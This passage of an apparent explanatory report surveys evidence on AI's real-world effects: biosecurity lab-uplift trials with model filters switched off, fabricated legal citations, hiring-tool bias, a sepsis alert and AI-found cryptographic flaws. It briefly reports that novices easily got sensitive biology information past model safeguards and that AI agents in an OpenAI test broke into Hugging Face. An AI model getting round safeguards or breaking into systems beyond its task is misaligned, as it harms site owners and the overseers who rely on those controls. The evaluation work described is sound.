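These experiments are least useful to the manager of the clinic with no doctor, because they compare AI with a doctor, a web search or another version of the same chatbot, but never with no care at all. The nearest case in Sánchez's review is a system that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a specialist reading them. In a trial with 900 people, it caught 87.2% of those who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. If nobody would otherwise examine the patients' eyes, using a system that misses about one case in eight is probably much better than waiting for a perfect one, as long as the clinic can refer the people it flags for treatment.

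## Experiments on whether AI gives novices hazardous laboratory skills

Biosecurity researchers have used the design of the medical trials to measure uplift, but here a large benefit from AI would be bad news.

Laboratory trials are needed because cheaper tests are no longer reassuring. Until about 2025, a developer could point out that its model did worse than experts on biology questions. Then OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to an essay published by METR and written by one of the researchers behind the largest laboratory trial so far. Such a model might make a novice dangerous, or it might only be good at answering questions.

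### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report on 153 people who spent 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI, so that the groups would start with similar AI skills. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone.

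The five tasks used low-risk materials to simulate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got an equipped laboratory and a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the goal. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a person completed all three "core" tasks.

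In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), and in the internet group 5 of 76 (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the results by task:

| Task | AI plus internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
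| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Active Site points out that because so few people finished, one or two lucky participants can change the main result substantially. Two more successes in the AI group would have changed the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

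After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together. The model shares information between tasks and allows for differences in participants' ability. The estimated ratio is 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35) for the three core tasks and 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62) for a typical task of this kind, including ones that nobody in the trial attempted.

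The intervals for the main result and the single-task result both happen to end at 2.62. The main result's interval, 0.24 to 2.62, is for finishing the whole core sequence and is based on nine successes and very few assumptions. The narrower interval, 0.74 to 2.62, is for a single task and depends on a model that the researchers chose afterwards.

Partial progress also favoured AI. Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group got through 21 of them. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at that task against 63% of the internet group, a difference that is statistically significant. (It is one significant result among many comparisons, and leaving out people who dropped out can distort a randomized trial, so it deserves less weight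 than the main result.)

### Reading the null result

The P value for the main result is 0.759. If AI made no difference, a trial like this one would show the AI group doing at least this well about three times in four. This is not the same as a 76% chance that AI is no use to novices.

A trial can also fail to find an effect because it is too small. The researchers assumed when planning the trial that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They calculate that at the internet group's actual completion rate, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

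Suppose that before the trial, a safety team thought there was a 20% chance that mid-2025 models doubled a novice's odds and an 80% chance that they made no difference. The trial would produce a non-significant result 64% of the time if the models doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if they had no effect. If the team learned only that the result was non-significant, it should lower its 20% estimate to about 14%. The actual counts were slightly worse for the AI group, and taking them into account lowers the estimate to roughly 10%. Both estimates are still above the 5% cut-off used earlier.

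The interval is more useful than the study's conclusion. The internet group's completion rate was 6.6%, so a ratio between 0.24 and 2.62 means that the true rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6% to about 17%. Much of the lower part of that range doesn't concern a safety team, because a model that confuses novices in the laboratory doesn't need special safeguards. If the true rate is in the upper part, the study missed a real increase in novices' success.

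If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95th percentile for a typical task is a success rate about 2.4 times the rate with the internet, and the chance that AI at least doubles success is about 13%. A college that wanted to replace some of its laboratory teaching with the same chatbots should plan with a low percentile instead. If it considered overestimating the chatbots nine times as bad as underestimating them, as the hospital buyer does, it would use the 10th percentile, about 0.9, and assume that they were slightly worse than the internet.

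Hong and colleagues say that an average uplift of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely on such tasks. A team that had feared a fivefold or tenfold effect from mid-2025 models can reasonably drop that fear, at least for novices like these doing this kind of work.

The trial would have had to be much larger to rule out a doubling in the full sequence. By a standard calculation, it would have needed about 460 people per group to have an 80% chance that the top of the interval fell below 2, assuming AI truly made no difference. Medical researchers use this approach to show that a cheaper drug is not much worse than an expensive one. They state the largest difference they could tolerate and check whether the interval excludes it.

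### Null results in company reports

Some developers have interpreted such results less carefully. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus using either an early version of Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. One person in the Kimi group earned about 85% of that group's combined score. Reflection acknowledges that the study is not statistically significant, but still writes that "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift". A sample this small with an outlier this large supports no conclusion about uplift in either direction. Because the trial compared Beam with another model rather than with the internet, even a clear tie could have meant that both models helped a great deal.

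Amazon's approach is more careful but has a related problem. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for uplift studies and tests them on plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Some participants planned with a model and others with ordinary internet search. Some of the search group returned the next day to improve their plans with the model, so the study could separate help in writing a plan from help in improving one. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. They rated some of the AI-assisted plans equal to expert instruction, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

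They count uplift as material only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Setting these criteria before the study is better than deciding afterwards what a result means. They also warn against treating early signals as final findings. But requiring significance means that danger has to be proven, which is the reverse of a rule-out standard, and it makes a developer with a smaller sample less likely to find a problem. "Not confirmed" for chemical, biological and nuclear plans should mean that the question is still open until someone checks how much uplift the data exclude.

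### Novices at a computer

Recent trials done entirely on computers have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of hard biology problems related to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants with non-science backgrounds answered the written questions, switching between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with or without AI.

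Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they did better on nearly all the tasks. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a novice who copied out the model's answer would often have scored higher. Bean and colleagues found the same gap when members of the public used models on medical scenarios. Even this large effect may therefore understate how much the models could help novices.

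The comparison with experts is weak. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so outscoring them does not show that a novice has a virologist's expertise. Most participants in the written tasks were paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, so those without AI had little reason to persist. The paper's ratio of 4.16 also does not show how low accuracy was without AI. *Novice Uplift?*, a sceptical blog post about the study, puts accuracy at 5% without AI and 17% with it. Those figures give a ratio of about 3.4, so they may be rough, or the paper's figure may be a ratio of odds. If the blog post's figures are even roughly right, novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

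Some computer-based studies have found no significant effect. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant improvement over the internet alone in planning a biological threat. It also describes an exercise by the research organisation RAND that found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. The RAND exercise used models from the summer of 2023, but the models' age can't explain the difference between Hong's result and Zhang's, because both studies used models from mid-2025.

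### Why the tests disagree

On a benchmark, an expert writes the question with the right vocabulary and the relevant facts, and the model only has to answer it. In Zhang's study, a novice used the model to answer the question, but the result was still an answer on a screen. In the laboratory, the novice had to decide what to ask, notice when the reply was wrong and carry out the work by hand, and a mistake at any of these steps could limit how much the model helped.

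Hong and colleagues have some evidence of how this happened. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because people learn a technique better by watching it than by reading a description. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture, though the models could have commented on one. The AI group's confidence that the models were useful fell between the second week and the eighth, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

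In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the trial by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that the models were partly responsible for the lack of uplift. Many readers had taken the trial as proof that novices are kept from doing dangerous work by a lack of hands-on skill, which specialists call tacit knowledge. The reanalysis looked at the DNA task, where the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group. Participants had to make some choices at the computer before any bench work. In the original coding, 56 people in the AI group got these right, but only 12 of them went on to succeed, so the difficulty seemed to lie in the hands-on part.

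Notebooks and chat logs showed that many of the 56 had ordered the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones, and that others had chosen an unsuitable method. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked. Of those, 12 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% calculated from the first coding. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway, so 41% is closer to a best case. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and handle badly written questions better.

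This reanalysis weakens the case for relying on a lack of hands-on skill as a barrier. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that "tacit knowledge" lumps together basic techniques, which people can learn in weeks or months, and expert judgment, which takes years. Hong's results partly support this. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on knack, but 55% of novices managed it with the internet alone. However, fewer than one in five in either group managed each of the other two core tasks, so there was still some barrier, whatever it consisted of.

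Trained scientists also seem to get less help from AI with lab experiments than with desk work. Hall's *Scientific American* article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT with that finding. Part of the reason may be that benchmarks are too tidy. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks built on routine experimental data, because tests that use charts and images picked for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of daily laboratory work.

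SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published in December, describes OpenAI's newest flagship as highly capable on biology benchmarks, with no step change from earlier models. One would expect this result whether or not novices can now do far more in a laboratory than in 2025, so another year of benchmark results can't settle the matter. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models.

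### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Median forecast: share completing the core tasks | Internet only | AI plus internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
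| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Nearly everyone guessed too high, whereas forecasts of benchmark scores in the same years had mostly been too low. Virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because people who have done this work for years forget how hard it is at first, but the groups were small and the ranking could be partly luck. These results suggest that forecasters underestimate how fast models improve at tests and overestimate how much that improvement helps novices in the laboratory, though the evidence for the overestimate comes from a single trial.

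Parry and colleagues also asked respondents for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, counting laboratory accidents as well as attacks, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, and answered again. The median fell to 0.2%, with 26 people lowering their estimate, 30 keeping it the same and nine raising it.

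This seems about right for one underpowered trial. The respondents had been badly wrong about the novices, but their view of outbreaks also rested on factors the trial didn't test, such as state programmes and accidents. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, they gave a median risk of 0.7%, up from 0.3%. If an outbreak killed 100,000 people, that rise would amount to 400 expected deaths in that year. The estimates are still guesses of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. In the first survey, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

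The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right about how much the models have improved, the 2026 forecast looks low.

### Trials and release schedules

According to the METR essay, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Hong and colleagues gave participants two new ones as they appeared, but both arrived in August, when the trial was more than half over. A team of four spent more than a year preparing the trial, while a company typically has days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

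The essay proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, separately from any one release, and using the results to check how informative the quicker benchmarks are. Money is a smaller obstacle than it looks, and finding people who can run a trial is harder. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for one leading biology benchmark and $2.9 million for another. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is cheap.

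Under a schedule like this, a developer operates for some months without knowing whether its newest model helps novices. The essay accepts this only for decisions that the developer can largely reverse. A company that controls access to its model can tighten the safeguards after a bad result, but it can't do so for published weights. A developer that intends to publish weights would therefore need the laboratory evidence before release, when it has the least time to collect it.

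The METR author also says that nobody yet knows whether such trials over- or underestimate the real effect. They may underestimate it because people are slow to learn what a new model can do, and because other developers take months to build good tools on top of it. They may overestimate it because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, broke the work into separate pieces and switched off the models' filters, which made the work easier than it would be for someone acting alone. But a supplied laboratory helps both groups, so it's unclear whether it makes the ratio between them larger or smaller. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

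For that reason the essay advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Classifiers that block dangerous requests take months to develop, and early versions block too many legitimate questions. A company that starts early can reduce the harm from a false alarm, which in the yes/no formula lowers the probability of danger at which safeguards become worthwhile.

### Novices or experts?

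Even if all these trials are well run, they face the objection that the people most likely to build a biological weapon may not be novices. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and American investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior researcher at an army laboratory. A model is likely to help people with partial training before it helps novices, because someone stuck on only one or two steps knows what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. On this view, novice uplift is a late warning, since people with some expertise will have had useful help for a good while before novices succeed in a trial.

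The argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. If one American in a million wanted to cause mass deaths, that would be about 340 people in the whole population but only 0.2 among the roughly 200,000 with biology doctorates. An expert would have to be about 1,700 times as likely to succeed as a member of the public for the two groups to pose the same risk. Experts may well have that large an advantage if an ordinary person's chance is close to zero. The assumption that dangerous intentions are equally common in both groups is also weak, because a group like Aum can recruit people with the skills it lacks.

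The main question is how much AI changes each group's chances, and there is hardly any public evidence for experts in a laboratory. Hong's trial found no sign that prior biology experience changed the benefit of AI, but everyone in it was close to a beginner, so it offers little help. Expert trials would be harder to run because experts are scarce and differ enormously in what they already know. Researchers could get around this by having each expert do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and comparing the results. The METR essay calls for starting pilots now. Until someone does, a finding that AI gives novices little uplift leaves out the people who may matter most.

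### A medical chatbot and a weapon

In the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, as in the laboratory experiments, a model's score greatly overstated what typical users achieved with it. That is almost enough reason for a health service not to offer such a chatbot to the public, because its patients are the typical users and can already search the web. If a later chatbot closes the gap by interviewing people properly, the service can adopt that one, and the only loss will be the months of delay.

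A safety team can take much less comfort from the gap. It must consider the few people who do unusually well, and the average result of 77 mostly inexperienced students paid by the hour is weak evidence of how a patient person with a year to practise would do. By the time better models or better users close the gap, the company may already have released the model. A null result can be reason enough not to buy something, but it is a poor reason to omit safeguards unless the interval excludes the uplift the team fears.

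The laboratory result is still some evidence in favour of relaxing. It gives reason to doubt claims that a benchmark score alone shows that a model is dangerous, and to care about the biologists whom an overcautious filter turns away. It leaves a developer in what Anthropic has called a "zone of ambiguity", where the evidence neither shows danger nor excludes it. In the example above, the trial lowered the chance that AI doubles a novice's odds from 20% to about 10%. A second trial with the same size and counts would lower it to about 4%, just under the safety team's cut-off. But that trial would have to test models no more capable than those of mid-2025, and developers have since released much better ones.

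## What courts, employers, hospitals and security teams have recorded

Controlled trials count an AI system's successes as well as its failures. Courts, employers, hospitals and security teams keep records for other reasons, and they mostly write down mistakes that somebody noticed.

### Invented citations

In 2022 a passenger, Roberto Mata, sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers researched a response with ChatGPT, which made up several court decisions and quotations from them. Neither Avianca's lawyers nor the judge could find the decisions. When the judge ordered copies, Mata's lawyers filed excerpts, which were also fake.

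In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), a lawyer testified that he had believed ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". He had looked for the full text of one decision, failed to find it and still relied on it in court. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He wrote that there is nothing improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He added that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had owned up when Avianca first questioned the citations.

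In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started a public database of court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinations (content that an AI makes up). He wanted to find out whether they were really a problem for courts. The database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

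Most recorded cases of AI hallucinations in court filings involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US cases in October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. For Britain, Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reports that 64% involved people representing themselves and 18% involved lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Few of the lawyers came from large firms. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the firms in 114 US cases and found that 90% had 25 lawyers or fewer.

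Penalties are usually modest. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, reports that US courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 cases in 2025 and referred 59 to disciplinary bodies. The most common sanctions were between $1,000 and $5,000. The largest by Vaquill's count was about $110,000 in fines and fees against two lawyers in an Oregon case. The judge called the case a "notorious outlier", according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

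Judges often punish lawyers more for concealing a mistake than for making it. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated*, Chief Judge Elrod (February 2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The lawyer had first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and had not mentioned AI. The court wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been frank.

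### Why the count gives no error rate

The number of cases in the database is roughly the product of three unknown quantities: the number of AI-assisted filings, the share that contain invented material, and the share of those that a court notices and writes about. If Americans filed 10,000 AI-assisted documents in 2025, the 524 US cases would mean that at least 5% of them contained something invented. If they filed a million, the minimum would be 0.05%.

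The count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin told Robert that he attributed this mostly to better models and tools, and that he did not think there were "that many cases, all things considered". That is plausible, but the count would also fall if the mistakes became harder to spot. Elrod wrote that the errors are now often false quotations from real cases. Nadia Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes tests in which strong models conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments. The count would probably miss these errors, because a judge has no reason to write a decision about an argument that nobody made.

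Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran detection software on 1,600 federal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The software flagged AI-written text in 1.0% of complaints from 2023 and 18.0% from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* calls such software a "suspect research method", although it wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT. Using a different method, Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, estimated that 13.9% of free-form complaints by people without lawyers showed signs of AI use in two large categories of federal case.

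People without lawyers have started about 25,700 federal civil cases a year since ChatGPT appeared, and 13.9% of that is about 3,600. The database has 308 US cases from 2025 in which such people relied on hallucinations. Dividing 308 by 3,600 gives a rate of almost 9%, but the true rate could be much higher or lower. The 308 cases include ones in state courts and involve every kind of document, while the 3,600 is an estimate for federal complaints only, made by applying a share from two categories to all of them.

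An experiment can measure how often models give false citations, which the database can't. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive default models of free ChatGPT and checked the more than 8,000 citations they produced. The share of false citations fell from about 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At about eleven citations a document, an unchecked GPT-5.1 draft would contain at least one false citation about half the time if the errors were independent. They probably cluster, which would leave more drafts without errors. The test stopped at late 2025, so it is compatible with Charlotin's view that the models improved in 2026.

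It also measures the model alone, whereas courts see filings that a person may have checked. A lawyer who looks up every citation can safely use a model that invents one in 15, but one in 80 may be too many for someone without a lawyer or a subscription to a legal database. Liu and colleagues tested whether AI could do the checking. Their best system, built on GPT-5, caught 84.4% of the errors they had planted in old briefs, but its overall score implies that more than half of its warnings were false alarms.

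The system also found real mistakes in briefs that lawyers wrote before language models existed. There is no database of those mistakes, so a reader of Charlotin's list can't compare AI's errors with the ones lawyers were already making.

The list also doesn't show who benefited. The share of federal civil cases that people bring without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% after it. Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints with signs of AI drafting and 53.6% of the others, with no difference in how often the plaintiffs won. AI may produce worse complaints, or it may let people with weaker cases file. The higher dismissal rate could also hide people with good cases who would otherwise have given up.

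### Who bears the errors of a hiring tool

An employer can judge a screening tool by the people it shortlists. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 200 of them are suitable, and half of the suitable ones are over 40. The tool shortlists 50 people, and 40 of them turn out to be suitable. The employer sees that 80% of the shortlist is suitable, compared with 20% on average for a random draw.

Now suppose that only 10 of the 40 suitable people on the shortlist are over 40. A suitable younger applicant had a 30% chance of getting on it and a suitable older one had a 10% chance. The employer's figure is still 80%, exactly as it would be if the tool had picked 20 from each group. US regulators use a rule of thumb under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate suggests discrimination, and here the ratio among suitable applicants is one-third. The tool is capable by the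 employer's measure and not by the older applicants'. (With only 50 places, at least 150 suitable people had to miss out whoever did the choosing. The tool is to blame for the ten places it wasted and for how unevenly it shared out the rest.)

Auditors can detect this without the employer's records by sending a model identical résumés under different names. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men than to equally qualified white men. At a given hiring cut-off, the gaps would change an applicant's chances by about one to three percentage points.

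Human recruiters do no better. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. Critics of AI screening who cite only the first study overstate what applicants lose when software replaces a person.

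The direction of the bias may also depend on the age of the model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the Kline design on 14 models released over three years, with 24,024 pairs of applications for each, and found that the bias had reversed between generations. Only one model favoured names associated with white applicants, and it also favoured men's names. Models that favoured names associated with Black applicants tended to favour women's names.

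These results are hard to reconcile with the 2025 finding about Black men. This may be partly because one study compared scores and the other compared pairs of applications. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports in its subtitle that "instrument effects", meaning differences that come from the audit itself, rival the demographic bias in such tests. An employer that switches models therefore needs a new audit that uses the employer's own prompts and job descriptions.

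Having a person make the final choice may not correct an AI's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, they chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, people went along with it up to 90% of the time. In some conditions the simulated bias was stronger than real models have shown, so 90% is an extreme case.

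A single vendor's tool can also reject the same person at many companies, even if it works well for each of them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines this "systemic rejection" with data from pymetrics, whose assessments influence hiring at many employers. The study also argues that auditors should check each job separately, because a vendor's average can hide a problem in one of them. For Asian applicants in one group of occupations, though, the overall ratio was 0.897 and none of the 36 jobs showed a significant disparity.

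New York City requires an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, with selection rates for each group. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out that these rates don't show whether the tool treated a particular rejected candidate unfairly. The US employment regulator's first settlement over automated rejection, with the tutoring company iTutorGroup, began when a woman applied twice with different birth dates and got an interview only when she appeared younger. Few applicants would think to try this, so they seldom discover unfair treatment by themselves. Older applicants are now suing together in *Mobley v. Workday*.

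### A sepsis alert and a prescribing pilot

Hospitals keep records of all their patients, including those a tool fails to flag. Epic, which sells electronic record systems to American hospitals, offered an alert for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Hundreds of hospitals used the alert before outside researchers published a large test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the alert on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre.

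Wong and colleagues measured the chance that Epic's sepsis model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the alert went off for 18% of all hospital stays and missed 67% of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The alert did find 183 patients whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, so switching it off would also have had a downside.

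*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), by Kamran and colleagues, suggests why the company's figures were so high. They got 0.87 when they counted the alert's scores throughout a patient's stay, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only scores from before the first order for a blood culture. The alert had been partly detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis, so it could score well and still be of little use to a busy ward. In 2022 Epic overhauled the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it.

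*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot that started on 5 October 2026, in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes for acne without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, doctors review the AI's decisions afterwards, and beyond that they check a weekly sample.

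How much each stage can reveal depends on the number of patients. If the first 100 prescriptions are all sound, the true rate of bad ones is probably below 3%. After 500 sound prescriptions, it is probably below 0.6%. An error that harms one patient in a thousand would probably still not have appeared, which is tolerable for acne creams but not for heart drugs. Because the stages are set by patient numbers, the estimate will be revised only if bad results can stop the pilot from moving on.

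The doctors' approval may also make the AI look more accurate than it is, because they see its choice before making their own. In the Spanish trial of a diagnostic assistant, doctors who could see a wrong suggestion gave the same wrong answer more often than doctors who couldn't. Utah could account for this by having doctors write their own prescriptions for some patients before seeing the AI's.

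### Abilities that nobody had recorded

Security teams have mostly seen the opposite error, underestimating what AI can do. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message or a program. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the strength cuts that work by far more than half. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, before anyone had deployed it, so no users were harmed.

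Anyone who judged AI's ability to break codes from the public record in June 2026 would have underestimated it. The finding doesn't show how often such attempts fail, since companies have little reason to announce failures. A hospital buyer would need that failure rate, but a safety team cares most about the limit of what AI can do, and one success is enough to raise its estimate of that limit.

In October the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws leaked early, and some organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's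 decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks. A filter that stopped models from examining code for flaws would have prevented these audits and left the flaws for somebody else to find.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the algorithms or disclose the methods. It describes no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. Both companies brought forward their own move to the newer standards to the first half of 2027.

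Two companies developed this ability separately, which suggests that it comes with the general progress of the models. Other developers may reach it soon, and they may not announce it.

### Which errors leave a trace

| Error | Who is likely to notice | Record |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer trusts an invented citation | The other side or the judge | A published decision |
| An employer trusts a tool that rejects good applicants | Usually nobody | Selection rates, if someone audits them |
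| A hospital trusts a weak alert | Researchers with all the patients' data | A study, perhaps years later |
| A clinic rejects a tool that would have helped | Usually nobody | None, unless someone runs a trial |
| A developer underestimates a dangerous ability | Whoever finds or uses it first | None until then |

Courts have much fuller records of overestimates than anyone else, because an opponent is paid to look for mistakes and a judge explains the result in public. Benefits that people missed leave almost no record. The Swedish breast-screening trial revealed the extra cancers detected with AI only because it had a comparison group. A hospital that declined the software would have had no list of the women whose cancers went undetected as a result. Vendors publicise their successes, but they choose which ones, so their case studies can't fill the gap.

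Someone who relied only on incident reports would conclude that AI does more harm than good in ordinary work, and also that it has few dangerous abilities. An underestimate of danger enters the record when there is a victim. In July 2026, for example, agents in an OpenAI test broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and California has sued OpenAI over the break-in. A year without an incident is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a safety team thinks there is a 20% chance that its model could help someone carry out a serious attack, and that a model with this ability would have a 10% chance of leading to a recorded attack in a given year. A year without an attack lowers the 20% only to about 18%.

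Deployers could, with little effort, start to measure how often errors occur by examining cases that nobody has complained about. A court could check every citation in 200 randomly chosen filings, and an employer could interview a few of the applicants its tool rejected. Current records only count the errors that someone noticed. Sampling ordinary use does not work for dangerous abilities, because hardly any ordinary user tries to break a digital signature scheme or make a pathogen. Finding those abilities requires deliberate testing, which developers are best placed to do because they can test a model before anyone else has it.

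## How companies decide whether a model has crossed a hazard threshold

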